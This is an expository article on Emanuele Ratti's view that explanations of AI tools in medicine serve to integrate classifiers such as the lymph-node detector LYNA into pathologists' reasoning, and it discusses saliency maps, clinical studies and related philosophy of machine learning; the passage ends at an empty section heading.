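# Emanuele Ratti on Explicable AI as an Interface Between AI Tools and Scientific Practice

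## What explanations of AI systems are and why medicine asks for them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a family of methods meant to make an AI system or its outputs understandable to people. Interest in it is especially strong in medicine, where a doctor who acts on a computer's recommendation may have to justify the decision to colleagues and to the patient. In June 2022 the philosopher Emanuele Ratti published a short commentary in *Philosophy & Technology* responding to Christian Herzog's *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine* (2022), a longer article published there shortly before. Ratti proposed that explanations in science serve to fit an AI tool into the wider process in which people use it.

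### Classifiers and their opacity

Many of these AI tools are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a digitised tissue slide, computes a score for each of several labels, and outputs the label with the highest score. Its developers collect examples that people have already labelled, instead of writing rules for telling a tumour from healthy tissue. A training procedure then gradually adjusts the numbers inside the model (its weights) until the scores match the labels as often as possible. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, trained such a network on 1.2 million images sorted into 1,000 classes. On a separate set of test images, its top-scoring label was wrong 39.7% of the time, a respectable result in 2013. Medical classifiers are trained the same way, with slides or X-rays in place of everyday photographs.

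Such a network is "deep" because it passes the image through many layers of arithmetic, each working on the results of the one before. It is also opaque, meaning that its users cannot know or interpret the inner workings that matter to them. Sometimes this is because a company keeps its model secret, but a deep network is opaque even to engineers who can inspect every weight. *High-reward, high-risk technologies?*, a 2025 account of the ethics and law of AI in healthcare, attributes this to non-linearity, meaning that the inputs do not combine in a simple additive or proportional way, so even experts struggle to tell how and why the algorithm arrived at a result. The effect of one pixel on the score depends on the values of the others, and a single pathology slide can have billions of pixels.

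Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, retells a well-known example of a hidden flaw in a model as a thought experiment. A hospital doctor has to decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat as outpatients, and uses a model that predicts each patient's risk of dying. The model has learned that patients with asthma have a lower risk than others. This was true in the training data because hospitals had sent those patients to intensive care, where aggressive treatment brought their death rate below the typical patient's. Using this pattern to decide admissions would be dangerous, because it would keep patients with asthma from getting the hospital treatment that had lowered their death rate. A doctor who knows that the model links asthma to lower risk will quickly spot the mistake. Adams is more worried about flaws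 that nobody has noticed, of which the model could contain any number.

### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

One response is to build a model that people can understand from its structure alone. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review by Innani, You and colleagues, gives the example of a model that predicts a tumour's grade from the area of the cell nuclei, the number of dividing cells and the density of the glands. If the model is a weighted sum of these measurements, a pathologist can see how much each one adds to the result.

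Alternatively, developers can leave the opaque model as it is and apply a separate procedure after training to produce a post hoc explanation. Innani and colleagues, who surveyed more than 100 studies, report that most explanation methods used in pathology are post hoc. They also warn against assuming that such an explanation reveals the model's true internal reasoning. Because a separate method produces the explanation, somebody has to check that it fits the model.

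Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when the stakes are high, developers should design models that are interpretable from the start instead of explaining black boxes post hoc. She thinks that attempts to explain black boxes are likely to perpetuate bad practices. Herzog raised a practical problem with this approach in an earlier comment, *On the risk of confusing interpretability with explicability*. Black-box models now come with attractive, partly standardised toolkits for explaining them, but developers of interpretable "white-box" models lack comparable tools for presenting their models to users, so a model that is clear to the mathematician who built it may still be of little help to a doctor.

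### Saliency maps

The post hoc explanation that matters most for Ratti's argument is the saliency map, an image showing how strongly each pixel affects a model's output. Simonyan and colleagues gave the method its standard form. They start from a model in which the score is a simple weighted sum of the pixels. There the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network has no such fixed weight for each pixel, but close to any particular image I₀ a straight-line approximation describes its score S well enough:

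S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w is the derivative of S with respect to the image, taken at I₀.

The saliency of a pixel is the absolute value of its entry in w, which measures how much the score changes for a small change in that pixel. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues take the largest value among the colour channels. The method is appealing partly because the whole map requires only one backward pass through the network.

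Suppose an image has only three pixels, with brightness a, b and c, and a model computes its score for the label "metastatic" (containing cancer that has spread from elsewhere) as 4a + 0.5b − c. Raising a by 0.1 raises the score by 0.4. The same change raises the score by 0.05 for b and lowers it by 0.1 for c. The saliencies are therefore 4, 0.5 and 1. The table also shows each pixel's contribution to the score of one image.

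| Pixel | Saliency | Brightness in this image | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 0.1 | +0.4 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| c | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The saliencies show that the model's score is eight times as sensitive to pixel a as to pixel b. They omit the minus sign, so a viewer of the map cannot tell that brightness in c counts against the label. They also don't measure contribution, since a and b add the same amount to this image's score despite their different saliencies. In a deep network, saliencies also change from image to image, just as the saliency of a would be the brightness of b if the score were a multiplied by b.

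The three numbers don't describe the disease. Pixel a would have a saliency of 4 whether it lay in the nucleus of a tumour cell or in a pen mark that someone left on slides that already looked suspicious. Even when the bright area of a map falls on a tumour cell, the map shows where the model is sensitive but not which property of the cell, such as its size, colour or outline, affected the output, so the pathologist has to supply that part of the explanation.

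Some evidence suggests that saliency maps tend to highlight the right object. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to draw boxes around objects in a public competition, although they had trained the network only on labels, not locations. Their method had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning entry. The maps therefore gave rough information about where objects were, and the researchers noted that a map might highlight only the most distinctive part of an object.

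A rough match is less reassuring in medicine. Innani and colleagues separate two tests that a highlighted region should pass. It has causal validity if altering the region changes the model's prediction, and causability if it helps a pathologist reach a clinically meaningful understanding. A map of abnormal gland structure might help in this way, but a map of the slide's edge would not. An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. Innani and colleagues describe the signal behind saliency maps as correlational rather than causal. In the toy model, changing *a* does cause the score to change. But in a deep network the derivative describes only the effect of tiny changes, and covering an entire gland is a large change. To find out what the gland contributes, researchers have to cover it and run the model again, and even then the blank patch resembles no real tissue and can distort the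 result.

Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, make the medical version of this complaint about a breast cancer classifier that comes with heat maps, which are similar to saliency maps. They argue that a heat map shows a physician that a region correlates with the output but gives no causal insight into why that region supports the diagnosis. They prefer a pneumonia detector that generates slightly altered chest X-rays for which its diagnosis would have been different. These are more informative because they show what would have to change in the image. But they still don't show what would change the patient's lungs, which is what a doctor wants to know.

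### Explicability

So far "explanation" has meant information about how a model works. Herzog asks for more, and calls it "explicability", a term he takes from Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*. Their committee of 12 experts compared six sets of ethical principles for AI, with 47 principles in total, and found that most fitted the four classic principles of bioethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. They added explicability as a fifth, with two parts: intelligibility, which answers "how does it work?", and accountability, which answers "who is responsible for the way it works?" Ratti follows Herzog in this, and uses the abbreviation XAI for "explicable AI", though most of the technical literature uses it for "explainable AI".

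Floridi and colleagues give explicability a supporting role. People need to understand what an AI system is doing to judge whether it does good or harm, and they need to know how it would act in their place to decide sensibly whether to delegate a decision to it. When something goes wrong, holding the developers or the hospital accountable requires some understanding of why. Adams points out that in the pneumonia case, an opaque model leaves staff unable to explain why one patient was admitted and another was not, and makes it hard to hold anyone to account if the model systematically neglects a group of patients.

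Some critics reply that a fifth principle adds nothing to the four older ones, because doctors who owe patients honesty and protection from harm already owe them explanations. Adams defends explicability as a mid-level principle that connects general moral theory with the particular demands of medicine. The dispute makes little difference to doctors and patients, since both sides agree that explicability matters and disagree only about whether to call it a principle. In practice, a saliency map can help only with the first half of the definition, because it can't settle who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis.

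### Herzog's case for explicable AI in medicine

In the abstract of his article, Herzog criticises arguments based on the notion of "whatever heals is right". On that notion, a tool that makes patients better needs no further defence, which is close to the view that proven accuracy is enough. Herzog answers that explicable algorithms strengthen autonomy, beneficence and fairness. Some of the benefit comes in direct contact between patient and physician, and the rest comes later, because explicable tools support a kind of scientific progress "that is informed through practice". In an independent summary of the article, Mattioli and Pelillo add that Herzog does not think accuracy alone is enough to justify trust in a system. They also cite him on automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's recommendations because it usually performs well.

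Ratti's commentary describes the core of Herzog's argument about knowledge as a "research-practice feedback", with explicable AI as the link between the two. The pneumonia model, though not Herzog's example, suggests how such feedback could work. A physician sees that the model treats asthma as protective, and objects. Researchers then ask why the data show this, and discover how much intensive care had helped patients with asthma. A risk score alone would not have prompted that question. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* also lists new insights for research as a reason to want explanations, along with checking a model for qualities such as fairness and justifying decisions to colleagues and patients.

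The feedback depends on physicians being able to disagree with the system. Ratti quotes Herzog's remark that an explanatory interface "can indicate the grounds on which it recommends certain medical interventions", so that physicians may reject the recommendation and choose another treatment. Ratti develops this notion of an interface. A physician who has doubts can check whether the grounds hold for the patient, instead of having to either obey the system or overrule it blindly. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* makes a similar case, but adds that explanations help to settle disagreements mostly where the error is systematic, and that random errors are much harder to identify. The asthma pattern is a favourable example because it is systematic and a person can state it in a sentence, whereas a saliency map gives physicians nothing so definite to disagree with.

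The ethical half of the argument is based on autonomy. According to Ratti, Herzog expects explicable AI to improve the decisions that physicians and patients make together, make patients more willing to follow their treatment, and leave more room for individual choice and hence for "lifestyle-compatible interventions". This is plausible, since a patient who knows why a system favours one treatment can say whether those reasons matter to them. Many legal systems also require free and informed consent to treatment. But a patient and a pathologist are unlikely to need the same explanation. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review from September 2026, recommends giving pathologists traceable evidence about the shape and structure of tissue, and telling patients in everyday words what was found, how sure the system is and whether they now have different choices. Herzog's argument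 depends on both kinds of explanation, and techniques that produce explanations for pathologists do not automatically produce explanations for patients.

Herzog expects these benefits in principle, but a defender of "whatever heals is right" could ask for evidence that they improve patients' health. In a follow-up conference paper, *Inexplicable AI in Medicine as a Form of Epistemic Oppression* (2022), Herzog offers an argument that does not depend on such evidence. He argues that inexplicable AI can exclude patients and physicians from the process by which medicine produces knowledge, and that under certain conditions this exclusion is wrong in itself. He grants that opaque tools may bring tempting short-term benefits, but holds that these should not outweigh the long-term advantages of a medicine centred on the individual patient.

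## Ratti's argument that explanations connect an AI tool to its purpose

Ratti (2022), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Practice*, finds Herzog's idea of an explanatory interface compelling but wants a version that also fits science outside the clinic. He begins with what XAI is supposed to achieve, because the usual answers seem weak to him.

### Trust and reliability

Ratti is wary of the common hope that explanations will make AI tools more trustworthy, because he understands trust as something that exists only between human beings. Someone who trusts a doctor exposes a weakness and expects the doctor to respect and care for it. A doctor who betrays that trust deserves blame, while a tool that breaks only disappoints its user. Artifacts can't respect or care for anything, so it would be odd to demand this of a classifier.

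Engineers could answer that they only use "trustworthy" to mean that people have good reason to rely on a system. The disagreement would then be mostly about words, and reliability would replace trust as the goal. Patients might also have more reason to trust a physician who can explain why she followed a system's advice. That would be trust between people, in Ratti's sense, but his commentary doesn't discuss this possibility.

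Ratti considers reliability as a goal of explanations, quoting the ethicists van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who write that we "do not trust unanimated objects, we rely on them". He finds this goal plausible, but complains that there is little discussion of how to evaluate explanation methods, or of how their performance relates to that of the AI tool. He draws on Watson (2022), who argues in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* that the vast majority of these methods disregard error rates and severe testing. A pathologist may know how often a classifier mislabels slides, but usually has no comparable figure for how often its saliency maps mislead, so the maps are weak evidence that the classifier is reliable.

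It is also unclear what an explanation should explain. Watson calls this ambiguity about the method's true target. In the pneumonia example, an explanation could correctly describe either how the model treats asthma or the intensive care that produced the pattern in the data. But a doctor needs to know about the intensive care to see why the model is dangerous. Ratti concludes that XAI is "a promising tool in need of a goal".

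### Effect functions and purpose functions

Ratti proposes the goal of integrating AI tools into the wider scientific context in which people use them. To explain this, he borrows a distinction from van Eck's *Mechanistic explanation in engineering science* (2015). An artifact's effect function is what the artifact itself does. Its purpose function is the role it plays in something larger. An electric screwdriver tightens and loosens screws, and in Ratti's living room its purpose might be to make it easier to hang paintings. The effect contributes to the purpose but isn't always enough to achieve it. Someone with a working screwdriver still can't hang a painting without knowing where the wall will hold a screw.

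Ratti applies the distinction to AI tools, and then again to the methods that explain them.

| Artifact | Effect function | Purpose function |
|---|---|---|
| Electric screwdriver | Turns screws | Helps someone hang paintings |
| Classifier of tissue slides | Labels a slide "metastatic" or "not metastatic" | Helps a pathologist combine the slide with other evidence |
| Explanation method | Makes the classifier more interpretable | Fits the classifier into the pathologist's reasoning |

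Ratti's main claim, in the last row, is that an explanation achieves its purpose when it helps the AI tool achieve its own. Making a model interpretable is only the effect of XAI, and an explanation could do that without being useful to anyone.

Ratti borrows fairly loosely from van Eck. In the abstract of his paper, van Eck distinguishes mainly between behaviour functions and effect functions, and uses them to analyse how engineers explain technical systems and their malfunctions. Ratti instead uses the notion of a purpose function to ask what explanations of AI are for. He gets a useful vocabulary from van Eck, but no account of what makes an explanation good.

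### The example of LYNA

Ratti's main example comes from medical diagnosis, which he describes as a process with several phases, including a patient interview, a physical examination and tests. Physicians go back and forth between these phases and often reason from effects to causes. One tool that can help them is Lymph Node Assistant (LYNA), a Google classifier that detects breast cancer in slides of lymph nodes. Whether the cancer has reached the nodes affects decisions about surgery, radiation and chemotherapy.

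LYNA was very accurate for its time. Liu, Kohlberger and colleagues developed it on 270 slides from a public competition and tested it on another 129 (*Artificial Intelligence-Based Breast Cancer Nodal Metastasis Detection*, 2019). The area under the curve was 99%, which means a randomly chosen slide with cancer had a 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen slide without it. LYNA also found 91% of the individual tumours at a setting that allowed one false alarm per patient. On 108 slides from a different laboratory and scanner, the area under the curve was 99.6%. The researchers also found micrometastases, deposits between 0.2 and 2 millimetres across, on two slides labelled "normal".

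Ratti accepts that LYNA is very effective but argues that its label alone is not enough for the pathologist, who has to relate the slide to everything else known about the patient. The classification therefore has to fit into what Ratti calls the "medical culture" of diagnosis, meaning its theories, concepts and trained ways of looking. He suggests that a saliency map could help, and cites the LYNA researchers, who describe how to compute one for their classifier.

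Suppose LYNA labels a slide "metastatic" and the map highlights a small cluster of pixels. The pathologist zooms in and sees pleomorphic cells, which vary in size and shape and have recognisable nuclei. Such cells often characterise breast carcinoma. Knowing the cell type as well as the label, the pathologist can compare the cells with the patient's original tumour, rule out some hypotheses and prioritise others. If the highlighted cells are instead histiocytes (immune cells that can resemble tumour cells), the pathologist has a reason to doubt the label.

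Ratti writes that XAI models can "indicate" pleomorphic cells, but, as with any saliency map, the pathologist has to recognise what the highlighted pixels show. This fits his argument, since an interface depends on both the tool and the pathologist. It also means that the map is useful only to someone who could have identified the cells without it. Ratti adds that even with such a map, LYNA's prediction should not be treated as definitive and remains one type of evidence among others.

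### What pathologists saw

LYNA's developers shared Ratti's starting point. In *Applying Deep Learning to Metastatic Breast Cancer Detection*, Stumpe and Mermel (2018) wrote for Google that an accurate algorithm alone is not enough to improve pathologists' work or patients' outcomes. In *Impact of Deep Learning Assistance on the Histopathologic Review of Lymph Nodes*, Steiner, MacDonald and colleagues (2018) tested whether LYNA would help by having six pathologists review 70 slides twice, once with LYNA and once without, at least four weeks apart. Half of the pathologists started with LYNA.

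The assistant they used outlined suspicious regions, in cyan for high confidence and green for moderate confidence, but had no saliency map. It could draw these outlines because LYNA outputs more than the single label Ratti describes. Liu, Gadepalli and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Cancer Metastases on Gigapixel Pathology Images*, designed the underlying algorithm to locate tumours as well as detect them, even tumours that cover only a millionth of the image. They trained the network on small tiles of tissue, each labelled for whether it contained tumour. For a new slide, the network estimates the likelihood of tumour in each tile, and these estimates form a heat map.

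This heat map shows where the model predicts tumour, unlike a saliency map, which shows the pixels a prediction is sensitive to. For example, LYNA might give a tile a 98% likelihood of tumour, and a saliency map of that tile might highlight the edge of one nucleus. The outlines in the study came from the likelihoods, so they showed pathologists where to look but not what in the tissue had led to the prediction.

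With LYNA's assistance, the pathologists detected 91% of micrometastases instead of 83%, and their average time on these slides fell from 116 to 61 seconds. They also rated the slides as easier to classify. LYNA wrongly outlined regions on 8 of the 24 slides without cancer, including an area of dead fat tissue that it marked with high confidence, but the pathologists recognised all of these regions as benign. Every pathologist did better with assistance than LYNA did alone.

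The design of the display affected how much time the tool saved. Steiner and colleagues first tried showing the full heat map in a window beside the slide, but in their pilot study this did not save as much time. They therefore put outlines directly on the tissue, drew them slightly too wide so they would not hide the tumour's edge, and limited the number of moderate-confidence regions to avoid distracting the reader. These choices fit AI into a pathologist's work, as Ratti recommends, without explaining the model.

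The study therefore weakens his example, because LYNA became useful to pathologists, at least in a simulation, without the saliency map that was supposed to connect it to their reasoning. Ratti could reply that the outlines are themselves an explanatory interface. If the explanation is for the label "metastatic" on a whole slide, an outline gives grounds that the pathologist can check. But then any display that shows where a model found something would count as an explanation, and the claim that XAI integrates AI tools would be nearly true by definition.

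However, Steiner and colleagues tested only part of the purpose Ratti has in mind. Their pathologists saw single slides without the original tumour, the patient's other slides or any additional stains, so the experiment measured how well people find tumours, not how well they fit a finding into a diagnosis. No group used a saliency map, so the results can't rule out that one would have helped. All the researchers worked for Alphabet companies and held Alphabet stock.

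One slide suggests that an explanation might have to give sceptical pathologists a reason to change their minds. The slide contained a metastasis larger than 2 millimetres, with inconspicuous cells and poor staining. LYNA outlined part of the metastasis with moderate confidence, yet all six pathologists called the slide negative when they had this assistance. Four of them also missed it without assistance. A good reason would have helped here, but an outline doesn't provide one. A saliency map would probably have highlighted the same inconspicuous cells, so it is doubtful that it would have provided one either.

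### A trial in routine practice

The CONFIDENT-B trial tested a similar tool in real diagnosis. van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*, followed 190 lymph-node specimens at a hospital in Utrecht in 2022 and 2023. The pathologists alternated between two weeks with a commercial AI app and two weeks without it. The app drew outlines, as LYNA's assistant did, but in red, orange and yellow for high, medium and low probability of cancer.

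The researchers mainly wanted to know whether AI could reduce the use of immunohistochemistry, an extra stain that makes tumour cells stand out and costs about €25 per slide. Pathologists needed the stain to find 40% of the metastases with AI and 44% without AI. The difference became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the size of the metastases (adjusted relative risk 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.88), because more of those in the AI group were tiny clusters that are hard to see. Pathologists also found 8 of 10 micrometastases before staining with AI, compared with 7 of 14 without AI. They spent less time on each specimen when they used AI, but this result comes from only 27 measurements of two pathologists.

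The trial illustrates well Ratti's point that an AI output is one piece of evidence among several. Whenever a pathologist saw no metastasis, with or without AI, the laboratory did the extra stain. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues propose skipping it in AI-assisted negative cases unless the patient had treatment such as chemotherapy before surgery, because the smallest clusters of tumour cells normally affect further treatment only in those patients. The same output would then lead to different actions depending on the patient's history. This workflow rule would integrate the app into a wider medical process without explaining its predictions.

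The failures had little to do with explanation either. In one case the app outlined a micrometastasis in yellow and orange, but the pathologist overlooked it. Each slide had about seven yellow outlines, nearly all of them false alarms, and the researchers suspect that the pathologist never checked this one. They want to sort the outlines into galleries by colour so that pathologists can review them faster. In a survey of the four pathologists who used the app, one was neutral and three agreed that they trusted its output, though Ratti would presumably say that they relied on it.

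More recent tools also show locations. *AI for pathologists*, a retrospective test of the Utrecht app on 172 slides, describes the same three-colour maps, and *Evaluating the Performance of LYDIA* (2026) describes a commercial assistant that overlays heat maps of tumour locations.

This evidence doesn't refute Ratti, because he doesn't say that developers or users currently understand XAI as he does. He offers one way to think about its role in science, as a general characterisation of what Herzog describes, and mentions work by Zednik and Boelsen on scientific exploration that seems to him to go in the same direction. He also says only that XAI *can* help AI tools achieve their purpose. The commentary has had little influence so far, and the University of Bristol's page for it lists one citation in Scopus.

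### Explanatory pragmatism

The commentary gives no test for whether an explanation has integrated a tool successfully. Nyrup and Robinson (2022) come closer to one in *Explanatory pragmatism*, a philosophical account from a few months earlier. They argue that how explainable a system is depends on the audience and the purpose. They define a system as explainable to an audience to the extent that an explainer can give that audience the information it needs to draw whatever inferences about the system the purpose requires.

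Nyrup and Robinson apply this to a model from a Beijing hospital that predicts whether patients with severe disorders of consciousness will recover. The model is a simple weighted sum of nine features, some of them from brain scans, and it was 88% accurate on new patients. They consider it highly explainable to researchers, who can easily compare its features with other findings about the brain. It is less explainable to a physician who has to decide whether to use it in a hospital with different patients, because nobody knows enough about the brain processes behind the correlations to say whether they would hold there.

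Their third case, clinical reasoning, makes more precise Ratti's idea that a model's prediction is one piece of evidence among others. A physician has the model's prediction and a blood test for an enzyme associated with recovery. The strength of the combined evidence depends on whether the two are independent given the outcome. Suppose the odds of recovery start even, a favourable prediction is four times as likely in patients who recover as in those who don't, and a positive blood test is three times as likely. If both results are favourable and the two are independent, the odds rise to 4 × 3 = 12 to 1. If the enzyme only reflects the brain activity that the model already measures, the blood test adds almost nothing and the odds stay near 4 to 1.

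The same reasoning applies to LYNA. The classifier and the pathologist look at the same slide, so their agreement is probably weaker evidence than it seems, and a separate stain would be more informative. A saliency map could help here, though Ratti doesn't mention this use. If it highlights the nuclei that already made the pathologist suspicious, the classifier has probably added little new evidence.

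Nyrup and Robinson also separate two problems that can prevent such inferences. They give the example of a model that predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images. If the prediction depends on pixels scattered over several cameras, people can't connect it to anything they know about traffic. If it depends on a car park across town, they know what the pixels show but not why it matters. Pixels that show a main road leading to the junction avoid both problems. Ratti's pleomorphic cells are like the main road, since a pathologist can recognise them and knows what they mean for the diagnosis. The pathologist couldn't make such inferences from a map that highlighted scattered pixels or healthy-looking tissue.

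Nyrup and Robinson note that simplifying the system or training its users can be better than providing more information. They describe a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its users did not care what had caused the sepsis, because the treatment was the same. The users wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. Two specially trained nurses formed much of the interface between the tool and its users, monitoring the model and translating its outputs into actions for the doctors.

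Both accounts judge explanations by what they help people do, so both have to deal with explanations that are helpful but false. In an extreme case discussed by Nyrup and Robinson, an AI system predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and the family, who believe in astrology, ask why. If the only purpose were to give them a coherent story, the position of the stars would be a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but argue that truth or accuracy is nearly always among the purposes too, and that giving families only a coherent story would be paternalistic and possibly manipulative. Ratti needs a similar accuracy condition, because a saliency map that highlights convincing tumour cells but misrepresents what the classifier responded to could fit easily into a pathologist's reasoning and make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive.

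## How Ratti's later work connects machine learning models to scientific knowledge

In his commentary, Ratti says little about what scientists must do to fit a model into their field's reasoning. He has since addressed related questions in a paper with Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini, and in a book chapter on how much control scientists keep over machine learning. Neither the paper's first draft nor the chapter cites the commentary, so any link is a matter of interpretation, but both deal with the gap between a model and its users' concepts.

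### Building a model with little domain theory

Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, ask how much domain theory people need to build a machine learning model. By domain theory they mean the background knowledge and concepts of the field that will use it. For contrast they describe the SIR model of epidemics, which divides a population of N people into those who are susceptible to a disease (S), infected (I) or removed (R), meaning that they have recovered or died:

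dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the rate of infection and γ is the rate at which infected people recover or die. Every symbol stands for something an epidemiologist recognises. The structure of the equations also comes from theory. For example, nobody returns to S because the modellers assume that infection leaves people immune. They need data mainly to estimate β and γ.

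The developer of an image classifier doesn't need such assumptions. Developers often choose a convolutional network, which processes an image region by region, because their data are images, whether these show cats and dogs or moles and melanomas. Training then reduces the error in the same way for any subject. Termine and colleagues call such steps "theory-indifferent", meaning that domain theory may help but isn't required. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, is an exception, since its designers drew heavily on what biologists know about protein folding.

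Older classifiers for psychiatric brain scans relied on measurements researchers had chosen, such as the thickness of the cortex. Deep networks compute their own features from the pixels, and these may not correspond to anything psychiatrists have a name for. In an August rewrite of the paper, Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025) imagine a developer who trains a network to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans and then retrains it to detect arthritis in knee scans, without learning anything about knees.

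Somebody still has to know about knees to label the scans. Termine and colleagues acknowledge this with the notion of "theory-infection", in which the knowledge of the people who prepared the data passes into the model, although the developer never uses it explicitly. They also measure success by accuracy on data that resemble the training data, which is a narrow standard. If the network did badly on scans from another hospital, the developer might well need a radiologist to find out why.

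Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, argues that machine learning does not make theory-free inference possible and must rely on conceptual or theoretical resources to get started. Part of the disagreement with Termine and colleagues is about where model-building begins. They treat data preparation as an earlier, separate job, usually done by other people. If data preparation counts as part of building the model, their claim becomes much weaker.

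### The semantic gap and theory-aid

In the 2024 draft, Termine and colleagues argue that theory-indifference leaves a "structural semantic gap", because the components of a model don't straightforwardly match the concepts of the field. Experts close this gap through what the draft calls "theory-aid", using domain theory to interpret the finished model and direct its use. Termine and colleagues consider this necessary whenever experts want more from a model than predictions or classifications, such as help with designing experiments.

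For molecular biology, they understand theory as a "store" of accepted components, a notion they take from the philosopher Lindley Darden. Biologists build their explanations from the entities in this store, such as genes and enzymes, and from larger units such as ribosomes. The store resembles the "medical culture" of Ratti's commentary. A pathologist who looks at the pixels in a saliency map and recognises pleomorphic cells is using a concept from the store of pathology, so the LYNA example is a case of theory-aid, though the commentary doesn't use that term. It is less clear whether the pathologist needs theory-aid. Someone who only wants to know whether a slide contains a tumour is using LYNA as a classifier, but someone who compares the cells with the patient's original tumour is doing more than that.

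The 2025 rewrite drops theory-aid as a category. It sets aside the use of models because Termine and colleagues agree with other philosophers that scientists need domain knowledge to use them. The abstract of the final version, published in *Synthese* in February (Termine, Ratti and Facchini 2026), mentions theory-infection but not theory-aid. Termine and colleagues seem to have dropped the term because the point was uncontroversial, not because they had changed their minds.

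### A classifier of cancer-causing mutations

The draft's main example of theory-aid is a classifier that Capriotti and Altman (2011) describe in *A new disease-specific machine learning approach*. It predicts whether a mutation that swaps one amino acid in a protein for another causes cancer or is neutral. Capriotti and Altman used 3,163 cancer-causing mutations from 74 proteins and an equal number of neutral ones. Their method, a support vector machine, looks for the boundary that separates the two groups by the widest margin. Each mutation enters the classifier as 51 numbers:

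| Inputs | What they describe |
|---|---|
| 40 | The amino acids swapped and their neighbours in the protein |
| 5 | How the same position varies across related proteins |
| 4 | The output of PANTHER, an existing program that estimates whether a mutation is harmful |
| 2 | What the protein does, in terms from the Gene Ontology |

The Gene Ontology is a shared vocabulary for the functions of genes and proteins, and Capriotti and Altman used a short version with 132 terms. One of the last two inputs is the number of terms that apply to the protein. The other is a log-odds score (LGO), which they calculate by adding up a value for each of these terms:

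LGO = Σ log₂ [f(D) / f(N)]

Here f(D) is the frequency of a term among the cancer-causing mutations in the training data, and f(N) is its frequency among the neutral ones. Capriotti and Altman add one to each count so the formula still works if a term never occurs in one group. The counts below are invented and assume two groups of equal size.

| Term | Cancer-causing | Neutral | Ratio after adding one | log₂ |
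|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 79 | 9 | 80/10 = 8 | 3 |
| Kinase activity | 159 | 39 | 160/40 = 4 | 2 |
| Transporter activity | 19 | 159 | 20/160 = 1/8 | −3 |

A protein with the terms "growth" and "kinase activity" has a score of 3 + 2 = 5. If it also has the term "transporter activity", the score falls to 2. The higher the score, the more the protein's functions resemble those of proteins in which cancer-causing mutations occur.

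Capriotti and Altman calculate this score from the labels in the training data, before the classifier has predicted anything, then use it as an input. Termine and colleagues instead present it as a way for biologists to evaluate what the model has learnt. BioFold's *Dr. Cancer*, the help page for the online version, also lists the score as an input, and it is a very important one. With only the two Gene Ontology inputs, the classifier was right 92% of the time, compared with 93% with all 51 inputs and 64% with the 45 inputs in the first two rows of the table. Biological theory therefore went into this model from the start, so it is a poor example of a model that experts interpret only afterwards.

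Capriotti and Altman also used the scores for interpretation. They compared each term's score for cancer with its score for diseases in general to see which functions are specific to cancer. "Growth" scored 4.02 for cancer and 2.63 for all diseases, and "kinase activity" scored 3.30 and 1.78. A score of 4.02 means the term was about 16 times as frequent among cancer-causing mutations as among neutral ones. Termine and colleagues list "transporter activity" as another term with a high score for cancer, but its score was −7.77, which means it was more than 200 times rarer among cancer-causing mutations than among neutral ones.

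Even this comparison describes only the training data. To find out what the classifier has learnt, biologists could group the mutations by its predictions instead of their true labels and recalculate the scores. If "growth" then scored much higher than in the training data, the classifier would be relying too heavily on that function, and discovering this would be a real case of theory-aid.

Termine and colleagues stress that such an assessment does not show that a model is reliable. Biologists can learn from it how the model relates to their concepts, and hence how it might be relevant to their research, but not how often the model is wrong. For example, the version with two inputs can't distinguish a harmful mutation from a harmless one in the same protein, because both inputs describe the whole protein. This is true however well its scores agree with what biologists know about growth and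 cancer. To measure reliability, Capriotti and Altman repeatedly trained the classifier on most of the data and tested it on the rest, keeping similar proteins together so that near-copies of the test proteins would not appear in the training data.

### Explanations as starting points for research

The most important inputs to Capriotti and Altman's classifier already have biological names, but the features of a deep network usually don't. Termine and colleagues suggest that XAI methods often help experts connect such features to scientific knowledge. They leave the details to a future article and refer to Zednik and Boelsen (2022), who argue in *Scientific Exploration and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that, besides reducing opacity, post hoc explanations can help medical researchers refine the phenomenon they are studying and find starting points for further investigation. In a conference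 version, *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Zednik and Boelsen (2020) also say that explanations can help researchers understand what a model represents.

Suppose a network predicts from tissue slides which breast cancers will return. If saliency maps kept highlighting the connective tissue around the tumour, the network would be at least partly a model of the tumour's surroundings, even if its developers had assumed that it responded to the tumour cells. Researchers could then test whether that tissue affects the course of the disease. They might find that it does, or that the network is responding to a difference in how one hospital with many severe cases stains its slides.

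An explanation can be useful in this way even if it is misleading, because researchers have a chance to discover the mistake in the follow-up experiment. A pathologist who relies on a saliency map for a diagnosis may not get that chance. Explanations are therefore easier to justify in research than in the clinic, where Ratti's main example is set.

### Epistemic control

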